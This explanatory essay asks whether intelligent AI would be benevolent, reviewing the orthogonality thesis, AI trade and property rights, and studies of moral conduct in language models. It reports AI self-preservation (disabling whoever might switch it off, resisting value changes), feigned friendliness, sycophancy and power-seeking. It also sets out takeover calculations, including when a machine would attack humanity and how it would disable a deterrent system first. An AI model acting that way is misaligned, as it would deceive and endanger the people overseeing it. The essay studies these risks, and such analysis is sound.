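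Häggström gives an example in which outside pressure leads the paperclip maximiser to change its goal. A more powerful AI, devoted to preserving ecosystems, captures the maximiser and reads its code. The captor threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that a machine using a newer decision theory, designed partly to resist blackmail, would probably refuse.

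*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) challenges the thesis with cases in which a machine gains by changing its own goals. In one game, a machine promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Alice foresees that the machine will gain nothing by rewarding her once she has been nice, so she is mean. But if the machine visibly changes its utility function so that breaking promises is bad in itself, she can trust it, and it does better even by its original goals. For most such changes, the machine must expect to gain by its current goals, care how others treat it, and have goals that others can at least partly observe. More intelligent machines would make different changes, so their goals would depend partly on their intelligence.

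Miller and colleagues distinguish two forms of the orthogonality thesis. In the strong form, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment. In the weak form, each combination is possible in some environment. These differ from Yudkowsky's strong and weak forms. Their examples refute only the strong form, and Bostrom's claim about what is possible in principle depends only on the weak one. They accept that the full thesis applies to a machine that is far more powerful than everyone around it and so does not need to please anyone.

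Some of these changes would produce real benevolence. In the paper's opening story, a paperclip maximiser fears that its programmers will switch it off, so it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips, its programmers and the flourishing of humanity. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. However, its best option at the start would have been to pretend to be friendly. The same kind of reasoning could make a machine desire revenge, or hate any deal that gave it less than $80 out of $100.

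Benevolent goals could disappear in the same way. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser, and both agree to value the two products equally. A third machine, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because they expect enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips. The paperclip maximiser chose each change rationally but ended up hating what it originally wanted, and a machine that started out caring about people could bargain away that concern too.

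### Irrational but not unintelligent

A critic could still say that a mind that keeps pursuing paperclips is irrational, however well it plans. Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, shows why this may be true and make no difference. The philosopher Sharon Street worked out in detail how such a person would live, and *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) retells her version. Her character, Hortense, books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. When Tuesday comes, the pain will no longer be in the future, so she will care about it as anyone would and want to cancel. She therefore has to stop herself in advance, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital, and the plan has to work even though her Tuesday self will know every detail of it.

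Hortense may be irrational, but she doesn't lack intelligence. She predicts her own behaviour accurately and prepares for an opponent who knows everything she knows, and greater intelligence would help her find more effective thugs.

Petersen thinks Hortense fails even as a planner, because she seems to change her final goals twice a week, which violates the goal-content integrity that Bostrom expects of intelligent agents. This is a fair criticism of Hortense, but a machine in her position could edit its code so that Tuesday's pain no longer bothered it on the day. That would end the conflict without making the preference any more sensible. Street describes a person much like this, who meets pain calmly every Tuesday, and Petersen agrees that he could be coherent. A paperclip maximiser has no such conflict, because its goal is the same every day.

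Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object to what they call the "instrumentality thesis", the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has. They argue that adopting this view is a value judgement, because calling something intelligent evaluates it as well as describing it. A different definition of intelligence could include working out which goals are worth pursuing, and machines with that ability could disagree with their designers about final goals.

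This is a reason to think about which kind of machine to build, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues present it as a choice between possible futures. It doesn't imply that a machine built only to plan well would also judge goals well.

### Goals that still need working out

Goal-content integrity assumes that the machine has a definite goal to protect. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, reports that people who expect machines to keep their goals explain human changes of heart by denying that humans have definite goals. In their view, evolution left people with a muddle of instincts and social influences, and different ones prevail at different times. He finds this partly right but argues, much as *The Obliqueness Thesis* does, that an agent's understanding of its goal will probably change as it learns about the world.

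Even "maximise paperclips" is a vague goal. Petersen asks whether it covers staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap in use. He also asks whether something is a paperclip if nobody could ever use it because the machine has turned all the paper and people into paperclips. If paperclips must have some chance of being useful, the maximiser is much less threatening.

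Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is. This looks impossible, for a reason Petersen traces to Hume. Learning requires a standard for telling better answers from worse ones. If the machine corrects its goal by a deeper standard, that standard was its final goal all along. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

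Petersen appeals to specificationism, the view that practical reasoning includes filling in vague goals. A goal like happiness gives very little guidance until someone fills it in. So even if Dickens's Scrooge always wanted happiness, when he gives up hoarding money and comes to value good cheer, he is changing his idea of what happiness is, not just finding a better way to get it. Petersen thinks this process is guided by coherence, the overall fit among a mind's goals and beliefs, any of which can be revised. Seating guests at a wedding is a similar problem, in which the planner tries different arrangements to find the one that puts the most friends together and keeps the most enemies apart.

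Coherence alone doesn't make an agent good, and Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. So Petersen adds a claim about personal identity. Software can split and duplicate itself, so a machine planning ahead will find no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carries on its work. He argues that it should look back at its builders in the same way. They wanted paperclips for holding paper together, so it will make useful ones. One of its builders might have been a maniac, but no sharp line separates her goals from those of the people who came before her, or from everyone else's. The machine ends up seeking the goal that best fits the goals of all creatures, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

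The step back to the builders is the weakest. A machine might consider what its makers had in mind to understand its goal, but it need not adopt their purposes. Sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction, and people who know this still use contraception. Petersen takes the idea of a chain of agents united by a goal from Bostrom, but Bostrom distinguishes such chains by their final values, so a builder with different final values would not belong to the machine's chain.

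A machine with a vague goal could also cheat. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, warns of "thinkful wishing", in which a mind adjusts its goals to suit the facts, as when people decide they never wanted the grapes they can't reach. A machine free to decide what counts as a paperclip might choose whatever is easiest to make.

In 2016 Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He admitted that his argument might not apply to a machine with a simple goal, such as making as many objects of an exact alloy, shape and size as possible. By 2020 he called the comfort he had offered "pretty cold".

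Petersen's argument works best for a machine whose vague goal already refers to people. He borrows an example from Bostrom, in which a machine's goal is to realise whatever values Bostrom has described in an envelope. The machine would study Bostrom to guess what he had written. It would have little reason to harm anyone in the meantime, since harming people would probably go against those values. A more intelligent machine would make better guesses, but any benevolence would come from the values in the envelope. If Bostrom had written that his enemies should suffer, greater intelligence would make the machine better at identifying them.

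## The claim that intelligent agents cooperate because it pays

A machine with a pointless or even cruel goal could still treat people well because doing so helps it reach that goal. A paperclip maximiser needs steel and electricity, and the people who own them will sell only to a buyer they trust. Cooperation, trade and a good reputation help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently intelligent agent might behave well whatever it ultimately wants.

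The orthogonality thesis doesn't contradict this claim, because the thesis is about final goals and the claim is about instrumental ones. Bostrom pairs orthogonality with the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as survival and resources. Armstrong adds the ability to cooperate with agents "of similar ability", including the skills of negotiating, threatening and cajoling. One can therefore accept that a superintelligence might have making paperclips as its only final goal and still believe that it would cooperate with others.

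An agent that cooperates only because it benefits would not be benevolent, since it would care about people only as suppliers or customers. That may not matter much in practice, since people rely every day on shopkeepers who are honest because honesty is good for business. But the arrangement lasts only as long as the agent benefits from good behaviour, and with some goals it never would. The law professor Peter Salib, interviewed on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (*Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, 2025), grants that trade would not restrain a machine that valued human suffering for its own sake. Trade might also fail if both sides wanted something that only one could have, such as global dominance.

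### Giving machines something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could make peace pay. They consider AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humans and have conflicting goals. At present, such a system is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company will want to replace it. The AI can't pursue its goals once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable anyone who might do so. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with invented payoffs:

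| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and each gets 1,000, though each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. An AI could then agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because if the AI broke it by destroying humanity, there would be no court left to sue in. In their model, a successful attack earns a side 5,000, while each bargain earns each side only 3. But a side can attack only once, and bargains can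 continue indefinitely, so after 1,667 of them each side has earned more than it would have from a successful attack.

This calculation leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to gains that come later or may never come. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally mean more rounds before trade is worth more than attacking. But with a steady discount, trade may never be worth more. If each bargain is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 (3 ÷ 0.001), which is less than the gain from attacking. Trade can be worth more only if the discount is below 0.06% per bargain. That condition is easy to meet if the two sides make a bargain every day, since 0.06% a day is about 20% a year, but very hard to meet if they make one a year.

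Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Salib whether reputation could make new laws unnecessary, since most people honour small agreements that nobody would take to court. Salib replied that reputation works best among people who deal with each other repeatedly, and that a complex economy of strangers needs courts as well. Under current law, a company that paid its AI a wage could take the money back.

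There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in both cases faced opponents who could hurt them, so we can infer little from this evidence about how a machine would treat people who couldn't fight back.

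### Trade or seizure

Armstrong says in a footnote that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its goals. When it would stop depends largely on how powerful it is.

Suppose a machine and humanity each own property worth 100, and trade with humans brings the machine 3 a year. If the machine discounts the future at 5% a year, an endless income of 3 is worth 60 today (3 ÷ 0.05), so peace is worth 160 to it (100 + 60). It could instead try to seize everything. If it wins, it gets all the property that survives the fighting, and if it loses, it gets nothing.

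| | Costly conflict | Cheap conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's chance of winning | 50% | 99% |
| Share of property destroyed | 20% | 1% |
| Expected value of seizure | 80 | 196 |
| Value of peace and trade | 160 | 160 |

The machine keeps trading in the more destructive conflict, which takes its odds and losses from an example by Salib and Goldstein. It attacks in the less destructive one, although its final goal and the profit from trade are the same. The machine attacks when its chance of winning, multiplied by the share of property that survives, exceeds 0.8 (160 ÷ 200). If fighting would destroy a tenth of all property, for example, it attacks once its chance of winning passes about 89%.

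More profitable trade would delay this point. But in the case where conquest costs almost nothing, the machine would prefer peace only if trade earned it about 4.8 a year, almost as much as the 5 a year it would get, at the same 5% rate, from owning everything humans have.

Salib and Goldstein accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, but they argue that an AI would reach that point only if it had weapons that killed people with little effort, left everything valuable intact, and worked too fast for anyone to destroy resources out of spite. Salib points out that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance, yet it buys Guatemalan coffee instead, because even an easy war costs something. The point about costs is fair, but many Americans also think that conquering Guatemala would be wrong, and the AI in this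 argument lacks that moral restraint.

People could try to ensure that AIs still have a lot to lose from conflict. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could forbid AIs with rights from improving their own capabilities without human oversight. They also suggest an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if machines tried to take over. People would lose less than the machines, since most ordinary computing doesn't need such chips. In the example above, a credible threat to destroy more than a fifth of all property would deter even a machine that was certain to win. A superintelligence would presumably try to disable the system before attacking.

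The machine could also trade while it is weak, use the profits to grow stronger, and attack later. Bostrom describes a machine that cooperates because this is the best way to calculate more digits of pi. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn".

If people can see this coming, they have a reason to strike first, and the machine has a reason to strike before they do. Salib told AXRP that war would probably come now if both sides could predict that trade would soon stop being worthwhile. Even in his and Goldstein's model, trade doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights before AIs are dangerous, as a sign that humans intend to cooperate.

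### Promises that outlast the need for them

One of Bostrom's exceptions to goal-content integrity is an agent that verifiably makes keeping its word a final goal. This offers a way to deal with a machine that would otherwise betray people later. If the machine adopted that goal and, while it still needed partners, promised not to harm anyone, it would keep the promise even after it became strong enough to break it safely.

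This works only if people can read the machine's goals reliably, since a machine that planned to betray them would also say that it valued its promises. They also have to obtain the promise while the machine still needs their trust, because a machine that expected to be able to take whatever it wanted within a year would gain little from binding itself. And the promise rules out only what its wording covers, so a machine that had sworn not to kill anyone might still buy up all the farmland.

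Machines might find it easier to make such commitments to each other. Bostrom notes that agents able to change their goals flexibly and transparently could enforce deals among themselves. Humans can't rewrite their goals or let others inspect them, so they might be poor partners in these deals or be harmed by them.

### Comparative advantage

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something useful to the machine. At first they could sell natural resources, but once those were gone, they would have only their labour to offer. A machine better than humans at every task could still have a use for that labour.

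Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns because she gives up less than Alice does by preparing one. In the same way, a machine might hire humans for work it could do better itself if its time or computing power were worth more elsewhere.

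Yudkowsky replies to this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. He agrees with the arithmetic and gives his own example. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns and makes its own, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, the totals fall to 25 and 45 hours, so both countries gain even though Freedonia makes both foods faster.

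But the example assumes that Sylvania and its workers will still exist. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, and taking over Sylvania's land might save it more. Yudkowsky observes that comparative advantage did not keep horses out of glue factories once there were cars, because a horse's work isn't always worth the hay it eats. It also did not let Native Americans keep their land, because their labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a LessWrong post, adds that nobody has to pay people they can force to work.

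Yudkowsky applies this to sunlight. A superintelligence that built a Dyson sphere around the Sun would give up about 0.000000045% of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for the Earth, which he compares to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Being able to afford $77 doesn't give Arnault a reason to pay it. People could trade for the sunlight only if they could use it to make something the superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

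Salib and Goldstein offer a partial answer, which depends on which resource the AI is short of. They imagine an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it will pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need advanced chips to live and hiring them frees more chips to search for primes. If it is short of energy, it will do the maintenance itself, because humans need energy too and use it less efficiently. It would then do best to seize the world's power stations and let people starve.

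They add that a more powerful machine might solve its energy problem, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and find itself short of chips again. This may be true, but chips need electricity, so a machine that kept adding chips could run short of energy again. Human labour would have to remain worth its cost throughout, because a single energy shortage could kill everyone.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, answers the comparison with horses on economic grounds. Engines could replace horses completely, but he doesn't think AIs are perfect substitutes for humans. He adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology to become more productive, and that because people own the AIs, they can spend the profits on things other people make. These are good reasons to doubt that human labour will become worthless. Some of his critics agree that it will keep some value, but argue that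 wages may still fall below what people need to live on. And people can count on owning the AIs only if the AIs respect property, and whether they will is the point in dispute.

### Property rights without useful humans

Guive Assadi defends a version of the proposal that doesn't require human labour to be worth anything. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he imagines a future in which people live off land and shares while AIs do all the work. He thinks the AIs would leave human property alone because seizing it would make their own property less secure.

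Assadi's example is Alaska, where all the property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution, take the property and divide it up. He thinks they don't because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property have little reason to work or invest. When the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

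Filan objected that the AIs could take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi answered that most AIs would expect newer models to make them obsolete, which would put them in the same position as the humans, so they would not want a rule that allows taking everything from the useless. As Filan noted, this seems to require AI progress to continue, so that even the best machines expect to be overtaken. Machines that could keep upgrading themselves would have less to fear from such a rule.

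There is historical support for both views. Salib and Goldstein quote an account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of Jewish merchants. Foreign merchants couldn't recover loans from debtors in prison, so they became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant. The seizures damaged the whole economy, as Assadi would predict. But European settlers in America took the land of people they regarded as outsiders and went on trusting their own property deeds. AIs might just as easily see humans as a separate case. And a superintelligence without rivals would not need to worry that its own property would be seized next.

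## The claim that smarter minds tend to be kinder

The tendency claim is that more intelligent agents are more likely to be benevolent, though exceptions are possible. Someone who holds this view can accept that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and still expect never to meet one.

The tendency claim is that the probability of an agent being benevolent rises with its intelligence. The necessity claim is that this probability reaches 100% and no exception is possible. A rising probability can still be low, since it might rise only from 1% to 3%. People who expect a superintelligence to be good therefore also have to claim that the probability ends up high.

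The orthogonality thesis is compatible with the claim that smarter minds tend to be kinder. The thesis is only that a superintelligence could have more or less any final goal. Suppose that people build 1,000 superintelligences and 950 are benevolent, while the other 50 have goals such as making paperclips, counting the sand on Boracay or taking revenge on their programmers. If only 600 of every 1,000 less intelligent machines are benevolent, then smarter machines do tend to be kinder, and the thesis can still be true. It could also be true if only 50 of the 1,000 superintelligences were benevolent, so it doesn't help predict how many will be.

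Even the population with 950 benevolent machines might be dangerous to live with. If each superintelligence independently has a 95% chance of being benevolent, the chance that 20 of them are all benevolent is only about 36% (0.95²⁰). Twenty copies of one model would probably share their goals, which would bring the chance back towards 95%, but in the remaining 5% of cases every copy would be bad.

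### Three claims under one name

The post on the Effective Altruism Forum that compared an undiscovered law of motivation to the law of gravity complains that people use the name "orthogonality thesis" for three different claims:

- A highly intelligent agent could have more or less any final goal.
- There is a substantial chance that advanced AI will be neither good for humans nor morally good, so people should be cautious.
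- Intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so AI that people could live with is extremely unlikely.

Bostrom and Armstrong argue mainly that a highly intelligent mind could have bad goals. The post accuses people who worry about AI of a "motte and bailey" argument. It says that they defend only this claim about possibility when challenged, because it is easy to defend, and afterwards talk as if they had shown that bad goals are likely.

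The name may encourage the mistake, because many people who work with statistics use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", while Bostrom meant perpendicular axes on a graph. In a small poll by the post's author, 14 of 16 people said that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. When the author reworded the question, 10 of 13 people picked answers about theoretical possibility. The polls were too small, and the answers too sensitive to wording, to show how common the confusion is. The author guessed that between 20% and 80% of the effective altruists who know the thesis misread it.

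Yudkowsky did not make this mistake in the 2016 list that Caplan answered. He concluded only that AIs are not automatically nice, and then said there were further reasons to expect the problem to be hard. The claim that a bad superintelligence is likely depends on those further reasons. Bostrom also makes a tendency claim, though a pessimistic one, when he remarks that a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare.

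### Minds that people would choose to build

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has defended a tendency claim since at least 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he says that the orthogonality thesis may be true but asks "who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" His alternative, the "Interdependency Thesis", is that intelligence and final goals are closely connected in practice, so agents at a given level of intelligence are much more likely to have some goals than others.

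This thesis doesn't say which goals those are. Goertzel's main example was that a superintelligence would be unlikely to keep a goal as stupid as calculating pi. A reader replied that some people happily devote their lives to pi, looking for patterns in its digits, inventing faster algorithms, building special computers and writing books about it. If a person can be both brilliant and obsessed with pi, a machine presumably can be too. Even if Goertzel was right that superintelligences would prefer richer goals, those goals can still leave out the good of others.

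Goertzel makes a stronger case in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He recalls an argument that a mind chosen at random from the space of possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. He agrees, but points out that choosing a mind at random would be bizarre and difficult. He says people will instead build "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

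This is a good answer to anyone who argues from the number of possible minds. Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books make sense because authors don't choose letters at random. Yudkowsky's space of possible minds is so vast that, for any given defect, there is very likely a possible mind that has it, but it doesn't follow that people will often build such minds.

However, developers can't choose a machine's goals as directly as an author chooses letters. Training may produce a mind they didn't intend, even though it doesn't draw at random from all possible minds. Goertzel's phrase "at least some humans" also covers a machine that serves one army against everyone else.

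If Goertzel is right about builders, intelligence and benevolence could rise together without intelligence causing benevolence. Cars have become faster and safer over the past century, but speed doesn't make a car safe. Engineers worked on both, and governments required seat belts. Machines might likewise be kind because developers worked to make them kind, in which case a developer who stopped trying could build a machine that was intelligent but not kind.

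### The evidence from animals

Goertzel also thinks that intelligence itself contributes to compassion. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and earthworms, and he says they tend to have more emotional warmth. Humans care about a wider range of creatures than most other mammals do, and he says this is because greater intelligence lets us empathise with beings unlike ourselves.

Mammals differ from reptiles in more than intelligence. Mammals feed their young with milk and keep them alive while they are helpless, and a mother who does this needs to care about another creature, however clever she is. Octopuses are clever enough to open jars, but most live alone and many eat other octopuses. Humans run animal charities, but they also kill tens of billions of farm animals a year.

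The best test would compare many species on the same task. In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) ran standardised experiments with 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans, to measure how readily they helped others unprompted. By far the best predictor of helping was how much group members other than the mother cared for infants. Humans fitted the same pattern.

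Marmosets, small South American monkeys, show that animals can be kind without having large brains for their size. According to *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, everyone in a marmoset family helps to carry the infants. An adult with food will often hold it out, call the young over and wait for them to take it. In tests, captive marmosets may give away up to 80% of the food they obtain. Yet marmosets and their close relatives have small brains for their size, according to *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*.

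This evidence doesn't rule out some connection between intelligence and kindness, and brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence. In some groups of mammals, though not in primates, species with more shared infant care seem to have larger brains. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* warns that large brains, helpless infants, shared care and cooperation probably reinforced each other during human evolution, so it is hard to say which caused which. But if shared infant care is the main reason some primates are kind, there is little reason to expect the same kindness in a machine that has never raised infants.

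### The evidence from people

The largest study of intelligence and helpful behaviour in people comes from Sweden, where nearly all men used to take a cognitive test at 18 or 19 as part of military enlistment. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2023) matched the scores of 1.2 million people with official records of whether they later gave to charity, voted in the 2009 European election and owned an environmentally friendly car.

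They also compared the twins within 5,890 pairs. Twins have the same parents and usually grow up in the same home, so this comparison helps rule out the possibility that clever people are more generous because they had generous parents. The table gives the increase in the probability of each behaviour associated with one standard deviation of extra ability, or about 15 IQ points.

| Behaviour | Whole population | Within twin pairs |
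|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Owning an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) gives almost the same population figures for a later version of the study. The figures are relative increases. Turnout in the election was 45.5%, so an 11% increase from that level would raise a person's chance of voting to about 51%, and a 30% increase to about 59%.

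The twin comparison removes more than a third of the link with charity and nearly two-thirds of the link with voting, so family background explains much of the raw correlation. Genes may explain some of the rest, because Elinder and Erixson identified twins by their parents and date of birth, which doesn't separate identical twins from fraternal ones, who differ genetically. Some of the same genes might affect both intelligence and generosity. Differences in income, education and family situation explained little of the remaining link. In a subsample of about 600 people, those with higher scores also described themselves as more altruistic.

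This is evidence of a tendency in humans, but none of the three behaviours measures benevolence alone. A vote for a cruel party counts as much as a vote for a kind one. Elinder and Erixson say only that these behaviours have prosocial elements, and some of the explanations they mention are self-interested. Intelligent people may give more because they can more easily earn the money back, and because they better understand that others will return their favours.

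Experiments that measure generosity more directly have given mixed results. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. In public goods games, players choose how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone. Elinder and Erixson list nine studies of such games. Four found that more intelligent people gave less, three found that they gave more, and two found no link.

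Intelligence seems to have a clearer effect when players meet repeatedly. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites a meta-analysis of the repeated prisoner's dilemma across several colleges. For each extra 100 points in a college's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test, its students cooperated 5–8% more. But cooperating in a repeated game can serve a player's own interests, because the other player can punish a betrayal in the next round. The result is better evidence that intelligent people notice when cooperation benefits them than that they care more about the other player.

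These studies also provide little evidence about minds unlike ours. Nearly everyone starts life with some capacity for sympathy, and intelligence may help people extend it to strangers or act on it effectively. If so, intelligence would strengthen a concern people already had, and it would not have this effect on a machine that started with no concern for anyone.

### Learning facts and learning to care

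The philosopher Peter Railton gives a reason why intelligence might help to create ethical concern. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to what matters ethically. If the two kinds of learning depend on each other, engineers could not leave out the ethics without making the mind less intelligent, as they could if ethics were an extra part added to a finished mind.

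Railton starts from how children learn. Other people are the most important part of a baby's world, so a baby who wants to predict what will happen has to learn how people behave. By nine months, babies can infer someone's goal from what the person does. They may begin by assuming that other minds are like their own, but this leads to bad predictions, and they gradually learn that other people want and believe different things. He compares this to the way animals map a landscape. An animal finds food more efficiently if its map shows where things are in relation to each other, not just in relation to itself. A child acquires a social map on which she is only one person among many. By the age of three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

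Railton also argues that human intelligence is largely a collective achievement. People solve hard problems by sharing what they know, which requires them to be fairly honest and keep agreements. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which would learn to drive safely much faster if they pooled their data than if each hoarded it for competitive advantage.

Railton's evidence includes people who lack moral concern. Research finds that psychopaths have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad consequences, even for themselves, although popular culture presents them as cool and calculating. People with "Machiavellian" personalities are a harder case, because they can be intelligent and successful. Railton replies that they succeed by exploiting communities that other people sustain, and that no known community consists mainly of people like them.

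Railton's view is a tendency claim, since he doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Dung is right that a machine could understand morality without caring about it, but this doesn't fully answer Railton, who is talking about learning to respond to ethical considerations as well as to recognise them. If minds usually learn the two together, a machine that understands morality but doesn't care about it would be possible but rare.

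The weak point is the step from modelling other people to caring about them. Railton says that a machine could simulate other people's points of view without having human feelings, if it models their inner states accurately and gives their goals "intrinsic weight" in its decisions. Predicting people requires an accurate model of them, but a machine can do it without giving their goals any intrinsic weight. A con artist, for example, needs to understand his victim's hopes and fears very well, but caring about the victim would get in his way.

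Psychopaths' problems may also have a simpler explanation. Someone who can't pay attention or control impulses will have trouble both learning moral rules and planning for the future. If poor attention causes both failures, a machine with excellent attention could lack moral concern without being any less intelligent.

The argument about communities is more persuasive, but a community doesn't have to include everyone. Scientists, for example, share their results with each other but still experiment on mice. A million copies of one superintelligence could be honest with each other and pool everything they learned, yet give no weight to human interests.

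### Moral knowledge and conduct in language models

Language models let researchers test the tendency claim on machines. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt. It studied whether benchmarks that supposedly measure safety really measure general ability, and one of the popular arguments it set out to check was that smarter AIs will be more moral.

They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They found the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most, and used it as each model's capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety measure, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. The correlation can range from −100%,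 when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when the two are identical.

Capability had an 82% correlation with scores on ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, so more capable models clearly knew more about morality. But capability correlated negatively with good conduct on two measures of how models behave. The correlation was −50% on MACHIAVELLI, which puts a model through text adventure games and records how often it seeks power and causes harm. It was −67% on a measure of sycophancy, because more capable models were more likely to repeat back whatever answer the user preferred.

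These results fit the distinction between knowing what is right and doing it, but the figures for conduct should be read cautiously. Scores on MACHIAVELLI hardly differed between models, so the more capable models were only slightly worse. The sample of 26 models is also small. Even if the models were independent, a correlation of −50% would be compatible with a true value from about −10% to −75%, and models from the same company are not independent. Ren and colleagues also warn against assuming that tests of conduct will always behave differently from tests of knowledge.

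The result for sycophancy is firmer because the correlation was almost the same, −66%, in base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. A model that is better at predicting text may be better at guessing which answer a user would welcome. If so, greater ability would make conduct worse, though people could presumably train a capable model not to be sycophantic. The chat models in the study included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which newer systems have long overtaken, so the figures don't describe today's best models.

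### What larger models prefer

A later study asked what models want. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and made the models choose between them. To turn the choices into values, they assigned each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and looked for the numbers that best fitted the formula

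P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ converts a difference in utility into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model should choose each half the time. If x's average utility is higher by an amount equal to the denominator, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models' preferences better, which means that those preferences were more consistent. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the cases tested. When they answered open questions instead of choosing between two options, they named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. So their preferences had some connection with their open answers, but this doesn't show that the models would act on them.

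More capable models were more averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, which is encouraging, though there were a few exceptions among capable models. The models' liking for non-coercive power did not change with capability. More capable models were also more opposed to futures in which their own values had changed. This looks like goal-content integrity, but Mazeika and colleagues found no sign that the models actively resisted changes.

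Larger models' values also became more similar to each other. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because companies train their models on much of the same text. If so, larger models may agree more because they learn that text more thoroughly, including its mistakes, and their agreement would be weak evidence that intelligent minds converge on the right values.

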